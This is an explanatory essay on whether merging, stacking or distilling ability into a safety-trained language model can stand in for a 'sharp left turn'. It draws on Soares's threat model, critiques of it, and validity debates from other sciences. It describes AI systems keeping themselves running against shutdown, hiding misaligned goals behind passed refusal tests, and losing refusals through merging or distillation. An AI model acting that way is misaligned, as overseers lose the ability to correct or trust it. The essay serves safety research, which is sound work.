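# Is capability added by merging or distillation a valid analogue of a sharp capability jump?

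## What is a sharp capability jump, and how would a composition experiment test it?

A capability jump is a large gain in what an AI model can do over a short stretch of development. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give a model most of its abilities by training it on enormous amounts of text and then on problems with checkable answers. They also give it safety training, which rewards it for behavior such as refusing to help make a bioweapon. The model receives safety training at its current level of ability, and some AI safety researchers expect that this training would no longer be adequate after a sudden and broad enough gain.

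The best-known form of this worry is the sharp left turn. The Alignment Forum's *sharp left turn* entry describes a scenario in which an AI's capabilities come to generalise across many domains during training, but its earlier alignment properties do not carry over to the new domains. Alignment is the fit between what a system aims at and what people want from it. Researchers cannot stage that event in a laboratory, but they can take a safety-trained model, add ability to it from another model, and check whether it still refuses what it used to refuse. This is a composition experiment, and how much it could tell us about the sharp left turn depends on what exactly the turn is.

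### Soares's argument

The phrase comes from *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He starts by guessing that a team will at some point build an AI that handles situations far from its training well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. His precedent is humans, who reached the Moon even though their ancestors were not selected for rocket engineering.

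Soares argues that ability spreads like that while alignment doesn't because good thinking is much the same everywhere. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the laws of arithmetic underlie every particular fact about counting apples. He calls this an attractor well, meaning that once training has pushed a system far enough towards good thinking, it will go the rest of the way, wherever it started. But the well has what he calls a free parameter, which is the purpose the system uses its good thinking for. Two systems could reason equally well and pursue quite different ends, and nothing in the reasoning favours the ends their developers intended.

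So far, this describes a system whose abilities improve without its goals improving. Soares also thinks the jump in ability breaks alignment that used to work. For almost any objective, a system that can plan has a reason to keep itself running, since it achieves nothing once someone switches it off. Safety researchers call such reasons instrumental. Training a model to accept shutdown suppresses that reason without removing it, and Soares expects this training to become less reliable as the system gets better at reasoning.

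He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains its AIs in games and simulations and finds alignment easy. The AIs learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions as correctly as any others. OpenMind also trains its system out of a reasoning error, the habit of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the turn, that lesson carries over because accuracy helps with any goal, but the lesson about accepting shutdown does not. This contrast is probably the clearest statement of the argument, since the same company trained both lessons into the same system and only one of them was supported by good reasoning.

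His other illustration is evolution, and much of the later debate concerns it. Natural selection shaped human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives leave behind. It did so through desires such as hunger and lust, which served fitness well enough at the time. When humans became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they kept their old desires rather than adopting fitness as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

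A test of this has to target the kind of ability Soares means, which is intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", of the sort that humans have and chimps lack. He thinks an AI that rewrites its own code is one route to the turn, but not a necessary one. A model that goes from mediocre to excellent at mathematics has had a capability jump, but that alone doesn't make it general in Soares's sense, because the gap between humans and chimps isn't limited to one subject.

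In a follow-up post, Soares expects many of the gains to come from outside training. Human abilities lie more in culture and textbooks than in genomes, and he expects something similar of AI. He also doubts that capability and alignment, which seem tightly coupled in present systems, will stay coupled after the turn.

The original post also lists in advance some findings that Soares would not count against his view. He writes that language models answering moral questions as well as they answer other questions is "not much evidence either way". He expects AIs before the turn to improve on various alignment measures and to give people a false sense of security. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without any turn, though he can't say beforehand which thresholds. He admits that this is inconvenient, because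 people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. It is also inconvenient for experimenters, because if someone adds mathematical skill to a chatbot and it still refuses to write malware, Soares could consistently treat that result as not much evidence either way.

### Three claims and two replies

The sharp left turn packs several predictions together, and Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, pulled them apart:

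1. Capabilities generalise far, to many domains for which nobody optimised the system. Two optional additions raise the stakes: that the gains arrive in all domains at once, and that they arrive in a discrete step.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before stop working during this transition, because the new ability comes from something new or reaches a qualitatively higher level.
3. Humans can't step in, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't make progress on alignment fast enough.

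A composition experiment can't show that such capability gains would happen on their own, because the experimenter produces the gain deliberately. It also doesn't test the claim about human intervention, since the experimenter can discard a merged model that turns out badly. It might inform the claim about alignment techniques by showing whether existing techniques still work after a large gain in capability.

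A sharp capability jump need not be sudden. Krakovna and colleagues do propose one mechanism for a sudden gain that a composition experiment could come fairly close to imitating. A system's skills improve steadily, but a single missing skill holds most of them back. Once the system gains that skill, the others become far more effective. In principle, a second model could supply the missing skill. However, their own example is situational awareness, the system's understanding of its place in the world and of how its training and deployment work, which is very different from the skills people usually add.

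Quintin Pope's reply, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), disputes the evolutionary precedent. Animals learn far faster within a lifetime than evolution can change a species, but for most of history nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once humans began to pass knowledge down through culture, learning accumulated across generations and capability grew explosively. Pope argues that this happened for a reason peculiar to evolution. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning inside a system and then delete the results before taking one step of their own, so they have no comparable gain to make by keeping what was discarded. He still thinks AI progress could speed up abruptly, for instance once AIs do much of the research on AI, but he expects current alignment methods mostly to carry over. He also suggests testing whether a chosen technique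 for raising capability makes a chosen alignment technique less effective, which is close to a composition experiment.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviews both sides and agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but is still mostly pessimistic. He imagines a demigod who designs human drives 100,000 years ago, tests the design in the Africa of that time, and returns today to find people with ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Human brains are basically the same, but people kept having ideas, picking out the good ones and building on them, and each round gave them options that the designer had never tested. Byrnes takes the sharp left turn to be the point when AIs begin to learn in this open-ended way without human help. Nothing weeds out bad aims during this learning as reliably as experiments and self-consistency weed out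 false beliefs.

Byrnes concedes to the optimists that preferences an AI learned from people could guide it well past its present abilities, because people often know what they want long before they know how to get it. He is firmly against making a super-plague, for example, though he has no idea how to make one. But he doubts whether the AI's good motives would hold up through repeated rounds of new ideas. When a commenter argued for optimism because progress comes gradually, Byrnes answered that nobody can settle the dispute by observing current language models, because they have not yet made the turn. He was writing about the models public at the start of 2025.

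Pope's explanation seems to weaken the evolutionary precedent. Soares's point about the free parameter still stands because it never depended on evolution, but it now has little evidence behind it. If Pope is right, alignment and capability techniques interfere to some ordinary degree, and experimenters should measure how much. But if Byrnes is right, adding a skill to a model isn't a relevant test unless that skill is the ability to keep learning indefinitely on its own.

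### The basic experiment

A composition experiment needs a recipient model that has had safety training and a donor model that is better at something. The experimenter measures the recipient's safety and ability, adds ability from the donor, and measures both again. Safety has survived if it stays near its earlier level. The experimenter can add the ability by merging, which combines the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without further training; by stacking, which joins one model's layers to the other's; or by distillation, which trains the recipient to imitate the donor.

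Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, ran a fairly pure version of this experiment. They merged skill in mathematics into three modest-sized, downloadable chat models. As a contrast, they separately merged in the changes from an "uncensored" model, whose makers had removed its refusals. Using four merging methods and five strengths of the added ingredient, they produced 120 merged models. They gave each one 400 harmful requests and counted a failure only when two automatic judges both found the answer unsafe. They measured ability with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Testing the original models first matters because they already complied with very different shares of the harmful requests (17, 20 and 48 per cent). A merged model that complied with 48 per cent would look very unsafe, but if it came from the third original, merging would not have raised its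 compliance rate.

Checking ability matters as much. *ReasonAny* (2026), which presents a method for merging reasoning into other models, shows how easily a merge can fail to add the ability. The reasoning donor scored 87 on GSM8K. Plain linear merging produced a model that scored 50, and DARE, a standard technique that randomly drops some of the changes and scales up the rest, produced one that scored below 1. Neither merge produced a capability jump, whatever happened to safety. Ma and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which the merge breaks a model so badly that it refuses everything and therefore looks perfectly safe. For this reason, they report ability beside every safety figure.

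Composition experiments are appealing because merging takes almost no resources. It needs no training data or training steps, and public model hubs already hold tens of thousands of merged models. A researcher outside the big companies can repeat a merge on the same two models, vary the strength of the donor's contribution (from a fifth to two fifths, for example), or swap the donor while keeping everything else fixed. The researcher also decides when the jump happens, so it is easy to compare the model before and after. A gain that arises during training is much harder to study this way, because it requires a training run, often a large one inside a company, and many things about the model change together.

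The experiment measures trained safety, meaning behaviour instilled by safety training, such as refusing harmful requests. This is narrower than having good goals, which are the subject of Soares's argument. In his follow-up, Soares describes a system that takes the turn, whereupon misalignments it had never noticed in itself begin to matter. On this account, the system's goals were wrong all along, yet it could have passed every earlier refusal test. Conversely, a merge might damage the habit of refusing without changing the model's goals, if it has any. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) concedes that alignment is "not obviously a single measurable quantity", and a refusal rate is among the easier quantities to measure. Careful merging alone cannot establish whether it is a valid proxy for the harder ones.

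Most of the available composition experiments also had another purpose. People merge and distil models to get useful ones cheaply, and they want to know how much safety is lost and how to prevent the loss. Ma and colleagues audit merges for practitioners who want to add a skill without reducing safety. *ReasonAny* and *AlignMerge* (2025) offer better ways to merge; *AlignMerge* compares a safety-trained model, a specialist, an ordinary merge of the two and its own improved merge by measuring changes in an alignment score relative to the safety-trained model. According to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), earlier studies treat safety as something to preserve or recover. That is a reasonable goal for engineers, but it affects which models they build. Their donors tend to be specialists, in mathematics or medicine for instance, and a team that has found a fix has little reason to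 test it with a far more general donor.

No composition experiment seems to have been designed to test the sharp left turn itself, but there are proposals for related experiments. *it matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failure, to study left turns empirically. A pseudonymous draft, *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?*, proposes finding proxies for how well a model generalises, such as training in code or in step-by-step reasoning, and testing whether models that differ on those proxies respond differently to alignment training.

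Some researchers have approached the question through training in which the model develops the capability itself instead of receiving it from a donor. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test in which alignment training came before reinforcement learning for capability, where a model learns from its own rewarded attempts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) identifies whether alignment survives later reinforcement learning of this kind as an important next question.

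## What makes a laboratory system a valid stand-in for one that does not yet exist?

Researchers can't compare a merged chatbot with a system that has gone through a sharp left turn, because nobody has built one. Other sciences have a similar problem. Psychiatrists study depression in rats and monkeys because they can't run every experiment on people, and physicists study flowing fluids because they can't experiment on black holes. Researchers in both fields have argued for decades about when a substitute is good enough, and much of what they worked out applies to composition experiments.

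### Three tests for an animal model

The usual criteria for animal models of mental disorder come from Willner's *The validity of animal models of depression* (1984). *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) explains them in detail. A model has face validity if the animal's symptoms look like the patient's. It has construct validity if the symptoms have the same underlying cause. It has predictive validity if exactly the same drugs help the animal and the patient, and drugs that are stronger in patients are also stronger in the animal.

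Willner applied these tests to learned helplessness, a model that began with dogs given electric shocks they couldn't escape. When escape later became possible, these dogs put up with the shocks anyway. Several kinds of antidepressant reversed the helplessness and the ineffective drugs tested did not, so the model did well on prediction, although Willner couldn't check potency because the drugs were all about equally strong. The model did less well on resemblance. Helpless animals share many symptoms with depressed people, but helplessness also occurs in other psychiatric disorders.

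Infant monkeys separated from their mothers are a better case for construct validity. They screech and scamper about, then become inactive. Young children who lose their mothers' company behave in much the same way, and the separation is presumably the cause in both. But psychiatrists disagreed about whether this childhood condition has much to do with adult depression. So a model can reproduce the cause of one condition and still be a poor guide to the one researchers care about.

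Willner could assess five of the 18 models only for prediction and seven for prediction and resemblance. The other six might pass all three tests. *Animal Models of Depression* reports that many models now in use still fall short, commonly because the cause in the animal differs from the cause in people.

Resemblance is the easiest of the three tests for a composition experiment to pass. A chatbot that gains a lot of skill in an afternoon and then helps someone write malware looks like a small sharp left turn, but so would a chatbot whose weights the merge had simply scrambled. Prediction is much harder, because Willner could use that test only where doctors already knew which drugs worked on people, and there is no list of alignment techniques known to have survived or failed in a sharp left turn. Validity therefore depends mostly on the underlying cause, and it is hard to see how anyone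 could check the cause of an event that hasn't happened.

### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers use a model because they can't study the target directly. To justify the model, they have to know that it works like the target in the respects that matter, but if they already knew how the target worked, they wouldn't need the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews the book with research on language models in mind.

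One way to avoid it is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Steel rejects this assumption, and I think almost anyone would on reflection, because it makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least about the two systems.

His own solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers break the causal process into stages and compare the model with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that would change the result. They can often skip the early stages, because a match at a later stage is enough if any early difference would have to show up there.

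Steel's example is aflatoxins, poisons found in mouldy food. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and people exposed to them get more cancer, though that might have had another explanation. Because a trial on people would be unethical, researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans don't. In rats the remaining poison attaches to DNA and causes a particular mutation, and human cells in a dish show the same mutation. The researchers could therefore establish that the rat is the better model without knowing the whole process in humans. Trott adds that human cells formed more of these attachments than rat cells did, which suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower bound. He also notes that this comparison is weak because the human cells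 were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats.

This would be encouraging for composition experiments, but the toxicologists had human cells, and nobody has an equivalent piece of a future AI. Researchers do have present-day models that became more capable through ordinary training, and they can trace the same stages in those, such as where in the network the new ability is located and what happens to the part that produces refusals. If merging and ordinary training differ greatly at one of these stages, that counts against merging as a stand-in. If they match, the case for merging improves, but only as a stand-in for ordinary training.

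Going further raises another of Steel's problems: some changes alter the causal structure itself. He describes a Malaysian village where an irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone gained. Then landowners found that two harvests left so little time between them that renting machines was better than hiring their neighbours, and they began to drop the feasts and bonuses that had kept those neighbours loyal. Someone who had accurately studied how extra rice affected the village in the early years would still have made the wrong forecast. The sharp left turn would also change the causal structure.

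### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists have tried to learn about a target they can't reach. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off radiation, but it would be far too faint to detect against the background radiation of the universe. His calculation also relies on known physics at wavelengths so short that physicists expect that physics to fail. In 1981 William Unruh suggested studying a fluid that speeds up until it flows faster than sound. Beyond that point sound can't travel upstream, much as light can't get out of a black hole.

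The likeness is mathematical. The equation for sound in such a fluid contains the term *c*ₛ² − *v*², where *c*ₛ is the speed of sound and *v* is the speed of the fluid. In one standard description of a black hole, the corresponding term is *c*² − 2*GM*/*r*, where *c* is the speed of light, *G* the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the black hole and *r* the distance from its centre. In both cases the term reaches zero at the point of no return, and Hawking's derivation applies to sound as it does to light.

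In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported finding the sonic version of Hawking's radiation in an extremely cold quantum fluid. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) contrasts his talk of experimental confirmation with physicist Daniel Harlow's view that such experiments are amusing engineering and will teach us nothing about black holes.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that experiments on fluids could in principle confirm Hawking's prediction that black holes emit radiation. Researchers need adequate models of both the fluid and the black hole, and a shared mathematical form that lets them carry a result from one to the other. Dardashti and colleagues accept that the shared form isn't enough, because the reasons for trusting the fluid model don't show whether its assumptions hold near a black hole. So they ask for further evidence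 from outside both models, and propose universality, meaning that the radiation appears whatever the system is made of at the smallest scale. Theoretical calculations give this some support, and experimenters could add more by finding the effect in many different media. The philosophers did not claim that anyone had yet met these conditions.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question. The argument assumes that real black holes fit the model that predicts the radiation, but whether they do is what physicists want to find out. An experiment on a fluid can support the claim that anything the model describes accurately will radiate, but it can't show that the model accurately describes real black holes.

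I find this objection convincing against the original argument, but it may also rule out sound inferences. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, point out that Galileo inferred mountains on the Moon from the shadows there, although nobody had confirmed that light travels in straight lines on the Moon. They would base the inference on physical similarities instead of shared equations. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, they ask that the known similarities be material, that they be causally relevant to the predicted result, and that no known difference undermine the comparison.

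Hesse's conditions suit AI better than the argument from shared equations, since nobody has equations for a sharp left turn. A merged chatbot and a future system might both be neural networks that learned from human text and then went through similar safety training. Those are material similarities, and probably relevant ones. The condition about critical differences is more worrying, because if Byrnes is right about the turn, a merged model that can't keep learning on its own differs from the future system in the most important respect.

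A similar argument to the one from varied media can be made in AI. If safety fell by a similar amount whether researchers added the same ability by merging, distillation or ordinary training, the fall would be less likely to come from a quirk of one method. But Nappo and Cangiotti warn that adding more instances gives little support when they have known differences from the target, and these models differ from the future system in many known ways.

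### Model organisms and the Minder study

Biologists study model organisms, such as the fruit fly and the mouse, partly to learn about other species. Shared ancestry is one reason to expect results from one species to hold in another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that ancestry alone is a shaky basis when the two species have lived in different environments.

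AI safety researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" for models that they deliberately give a trait in order to study it. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes those that make a problem as hard as possible, those that show how a failure could arise in realistic training, and those in which researchers build the phenomenon in on purpose. A composition experiment is a mixture because the experimenter builds in the gain in ability but not any loss of safety, so any loss that appears is a finding.

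Deliberately building a trait into a model may leave marks that the trait wouldn't leave if it arose naturally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such marks in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 model organisms, all made by finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about how to bake a cake. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and become misaligned more generally. Another six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The organisms came from seven underlying models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

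The team gave each organism and its original model the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the finetuning. They recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) halfway through the network for only the first five tokens (words or word pieces) of each sample. Then they subtracted the original's activations from the organism's and averaged the differences across samples at each token position.

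This average difference revealed what the organism had been finetuned on. When the researchers translated it into words, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the type of organism and the underlying model. When they added the difference back into the organism's activations while it answered unrelated requests, its answers resembled the finetuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about cosy cat coffee.

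To avoid relying on their own interpretation, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each organism had learned. Using the results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with fifty questions.

Finetuning a raw language model into a general chatbot left little or no trace, and adapting a model to a specialist domain left a weaker trace than narrow finetuning did. Minder and colleagues think the narrow organisms overfit. Every training example concerned the same subject, so a model could do better in training by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the trace, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the finetuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The third,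 a small Gemma model, had changed so much in finetuning that its result was hard to interpret.

If that explanation is right, more varied data should weaken the trace. The team kept 40,000 finetuning examples and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of ordinary text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of finetuning data and ordinary text, the agent mostly failed to identify the training. One small Llama model lost the trace almost immediately but also learned the false facts less well. The other two models' learning suffered much less.

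Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained model organisms may not be realistic stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour during broad training. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the target behaviour, but say they can't rule out further problems that this wouldn't fix.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that a model organism should also keep its general abilities and produce natural-looking output. They retrained 80 published organisms that followed a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car, on pairs of better and worse answers. The published versions' step-by-step reasoning had scored 47 per cent of the original model's level for naturalness, and retraining recovered a good part of the loss. A standard tool for reading activations improved most at finding the hidden rule where general ability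 recovered most.

Wang and colleagues are more cautious than the earlier team about mixing in other data. In a second set of model organisms, the ones trained with added chat data lost conversational quality, so Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in such data arbitrarily. The earlier team had mixed in raw web text, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Wang and colleagues prefer to average the finetuned weights with the original ones. They use this simple form of merging to make a model more natural, so merging doesn't have to make a model less realistic.

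Both teams gave their models facts, quirks or biases, and neither measured whether safety training survived a gain in ability, so their results don't show that added capability is unrealistic. A readable trace is mainly a problem when testing tools that read activations, and it may not affect whether a model refuses to help with malware.

Removing the trace left by training changed how well the models predicted text, so the trace does affect what they do. Donors in composition experiments tend to be specialists, so their training could leave the weaker kind of trace that Minder and colleagues found after domain adaptation. A merge could carry this trace into the safety-trained model along with the skill. If the merged model then refused less, the cause could be a constant bias towards the donor's subject rather than better reasoning. A more broadly trained donor would reduce this risk and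 would also be closer to the general ability that Soares has in mind.

### Three questions for a composition experiment

The added capability should be of the same kind as the gain people fear. It should be large and extend well beyond the donor's specialist subject. Ideally, it would include whatever is supposed to make the feared jump dangerous, whether that is Soares's general reasoning or Byrnes's open-ended learning. An experiment that adds school mathematics probably shows only the effects of adding school mathematics.

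One test of whether a merged model is a valid stand-in is whether its safety fails by the same mechanism as in a sharp capability jump. On Soares's account, better reasoning undermines the safety training, whereas a merge could undermine it by overwriting the weights responsible for refusing. Both failures would produce the same refusal rates but need quite different remedies. Process tracing is the natural way to tell them apart. This requires comparing the merged model with models that gained their capability in training, since those are the closest available examples of the system that does not yet exist.

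One test of a composition experiment is whether it predicts what real upgrades do. AI companies regularly release more capable versions of their models, so researchers could use these experiments to forecast which safety behaviours will weaken in the next version and then check. Willner's standard for drugs is a good way to judge the forecasts. The experiment should predict weakening in the behaviours that do weaken and not in those that hold, and the behaviours it damages most should be the ones that weaken most in the real upgrade. A good record would be evidence about upgrades of roughly the size tested. For a much larger jump, the forecast would still depend on the mechanism staying the same, which it did not in the Malaysian village.

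## How do merging, stacking and distillation add capability?

Researchers need to know what each method changes inside the recipient model before they can compare a merged model with one that gained its ability in ordinary training. Merging changes the weights directly, by arithmetic. Stacking can leave every weight unchanged and instead change the activations passed between layers. Distillation changes the weights through further training.

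The method also affects how realistic an experiment is. Several AI companies now build their released models by distilling a group of specialist models into one. An experiment that uses distillation may therefore resemble industry practice, which is harder to claim for one that merges two downloaded chatbots.

### Merging

A merge starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text and not much else. The recipient is a copy of it that has had safety training. The donor is another copy, which someone has trained further on mathematics, for instance. Subtracting the base model's weights from the recipient's gives the list of changes that safety training made. Researchers call such a list a task vector, written here as τ_safety. The same subtraction for the donor gives τ_donor. The simplest merge adds both sets of changes to the base model:

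θ = θ_base + τ_safety + λτ_donor

The merged model has weights θ, and the experimenter chooses the mixing weight λ. At λ = 0 the merged model is identical to the recipient, and at λ = 1 it also includes all the weight changes from the donor's training.

τ_safety can include more than safety training, because developers often teach a model to hold a conversation and to refuse harmful requests in the same stage of training, and subtraction can't separate the two. Similarly, τ_donor includes both the new skill and any side effects of the donor's training, such as a weaker tendency to refuse.

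Suppose a model has only two weights, both 0 in the base model, with τ_safety = (1, 0) and τ_donor = (−0.6, 2). The merged weights are then (1 − 0.6λ, 2λ). The model refuses harmful requests if its first weight is above 0.5 and has the mathematical skill if its second weight is at least 1.

| λ | Merged weights | Refuses harmful requests | Has the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.76, 0.8) | yes | no |
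| 0.5 | (0.7, 1) | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | (0.52, 1.6) | yes | yes |
| 1 | (0.4, 2) | no | yes |

The merged model has the skill only if λ is at least 0.5, and it stays safe only if λ is at most just under 0.83. If two experimenters merged the same two models, one who tried only λ = 0.4 would report that safety survived, although there had been no capability jump, and one who tried only λ = 1 would report that adding mathematics destroys safety.

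A merge can add the skill and keep safety only if the donor's changes don't oppose the recipient's too strongly. If the donor's first number were −*a* instead of −0.6, safety would need λ to be below 0.5/*a*, so the two could coexist only if *a* were less than 1. A donor of (0, 2) would never affect safety, while a donor of (−1.5, 2) would destroy it at every λ large enough to add the skill. Real models have billions of weights, and no single one controls refusing, but one merge is still weak evidence about whether ability and safety conflict. Trying a range of settings and finding that none gives both is much stronger evidence.

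Some methods remove conflicts between task vectors before combining them. The best known is TIES (Yadav et al., 2023), which first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Finally, it adds the result to the base model, usually after scaling it.

In the two-weight model (leaving out the first step), the changes to the first weight are 1 and −0.6. Their total is positive, so TIES drops the −0.6. With a scaling factor of 1, the merged weights are (1, 2), and the model is both safe and skilled. But with a donor of (−1.5, 2), the total for the first weight is −0.5, so TIES drops the safety change instead and the merged weights are (−1.5, 2). Safety can therefore survive a TIES merge because the method removed the changes that opposed it. Training has no such step, so when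 a model gains ability that way, survival under TIES is weaker evidence about it than survival under plain addition.

Merging also needs models with a common ancestor because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, as Song and Zheng explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose the first unit in one network responds to cats and the second to dogs, while in another network they are the other way round. The two networks work equally well, but averaging their weights gives two units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs. A network with *k* hidden layers of *n* units has (*n*!)^*k* equivalent orderings, so separately trained networks almost never match. Copies of one base model start with the same ordering and largely keep it.

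Even copies of the same model can drift too far apart to merge well. Song and Zheng give a standard bound showing that the error of an average of two models exceeds the average of their errors by at most (*C*/8)*d*², where *d* is the distance between their weights and *C* is an upper limit on how sharply the error can curve. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the bound. A real merge may do much better than the bound, but the guarantee is weakest when training has changed the donor most.

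Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Branch and Consolidate* that reinforcement learning (RL) in a single subject tends to keep a specialist close to the model it came from, and that plain merging can then recover most of its gain. Specialists that have gone through several kinds of training drift further, and merging them works less well. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use merging to imitate a sharp jump, though a large gain in ability doesn't always require a large change to the model.

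### Stacking

A language model processes text in layers, each of which takes activations from the layer below and passes a modified version upwards. In layer stacking, the experimenter puts some of the donor's layers above or below some of the recipient's, so one model's layers work on activations that the other produced. A layer gives useful output only for activations similar to those it received in training, so the two models need to represent text in similar ways. Even then, the experimenter usually has to train the combined model a little to get the two sets of layers to work together.

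Another version keeps both models whole and connects them with cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one network look up relevant information in another's activations. At certain layers, the recipient's activations change as follows:

*h*′ = *h* + *B*(*h*, *g*)

Here *h* is the recipient's activations, *g* is the donor's activations for the same text, and *B* is the connection, a fairly small set of new weights. The experimenter freezes both models' weights and trains only *B*, on problems that need the donor's skill. Since *B* can learn to translate between the two models' activations, the models don't need to come from the same base model or even be the same size.

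Because the recipient's weights are frozen, removing the connection restores the original model exactly, with its safety training intact. But the recipient's behaviour can still change while it is connected. Suppose it refuses whenever a certain activation is above 0.5, and a request for malware normally brings that activation to 0.8. If the connection adds −0.4, the activation reaches only 0.4 and the recipient complies, even though none of its weights have changed.

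Stacking can therefore help distinguish overwritten refusals from the failure that Soares predicts. The recipient is frozen, so if it refuses less once connected, overwriting can't be the cause. The cause might be better reasoning, or it might be a crude connection that disturbs the recipient's activations, as in the malware example. One check would be to train a connection of the same size to a donor with no useful skill and see whether refusals fall just as much.

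Stacking is less closely linked to current practice than distillation is. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a loosely related method, in which the Korean company Upstage moved parts of its previous model into a much larger one. Upstage transferred 5.69 billion weights, about 2.3 per cent of the new model's total, set the rest at random, and then trained the model on about 12 trillion tokens. In a trial with a slightly smaller model, the transfer cut the text needed to reach a given level of error from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. But Upstage froze none of the weights and made the transfer before the new model had any safety training, so this was a head start in training rather than a composition experiment.

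### Distillation

In off-policy distillation, the recipient (the student) learns from text that the donor (the teacher) wrote. The donor solves a large number of problems, and the experimenter trains the recipient to predict the solutions one token at a time. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L_off = −Σ_t log *p*(y_t | c_t)

where y_t is token number *t* of the donor's solution, c_t is the problem plus the solution up to that point, and *p* is the probability that the recipient gives to that token. The loss falls as the donor's tokens become more probable. This method needs only the donor's text, so it works even with a donor that researchers can reach only through a chat service. If they can also see the donor's probabilities for the tokens it didn't choose, they can train the recipient to match those too, which gives it more information per token.

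The recipient may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, because during training it always continues the donor's text, which is usually sound, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an algebra slip in the third line of a proof, the training text may not show how to recover, since the donor may never have made that slip. Upstage gives this as its reason for not relying on this kind of imitation, since a model that works in many domains will often encounter situations that its donors' text doesn't cover.

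On-policy distillation deals with this by having the recipient write the text and the donor score it. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, treats the following reverse-KL loss as the natural default:

L_on = Σ_t KL(*p*(· | c_t) ‖ *q*(· | c_t)), with KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ_v *p*(v) log(*p*(v)/*q*(v))

Now c_t contains the recipient's own output, *q* is the donor's probabilities for the next token, and *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. The KL divergence measures how far the recipient's probabilities are from the donor's, and it is zero if they are equal. "Reverse" means that the recipient's probabilities come first.

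The donor's tendency to refuse or answer harmful requests can pass to the recipient in the same way as its skill. Suppose, for simplicity, that the next token after a harmful request begins either a refusal or an answer. The recipient gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the donor gives it 0.1, so the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the recipient lowers its probability of refusing to 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. Training on such a request would therefore make the recipient more likely to comply. If the experimenter uses only mathematics problems, the training doesn't directly reward compliance with harmful requests, so any loss of safety has to be a side effect.

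Reverse KL also lets the recipient copy only part of what the donor does. Suppose the donor uses algebra for half of its solutions and geometry for the other half. A recipient that always uses algebra has a reverse-KL loss of only about 0.69 at the point where it chooses a method. Off-policy training would push it to learn both methods, because the loss on the geometry solutions grows without limit as the recipient's probability of producing them approaches zero. This is one reason to expect the two versions to disturb a recipient's existing habits to different degrees.

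On-policy distillation needs the donor's probabilities for text the recipient wrote, and chat services rarely provide them. It works most simply when both models divide text into tokens in the same way. The recipient learns only from text it generates, so if it never produces the donor's best line of reasoning, it gets no detailed feedback on that reasoning. Zhang points out that the donor also has to assign probabilities to text full of mistakes it might never have made, and those probabilities can be a poor guide.

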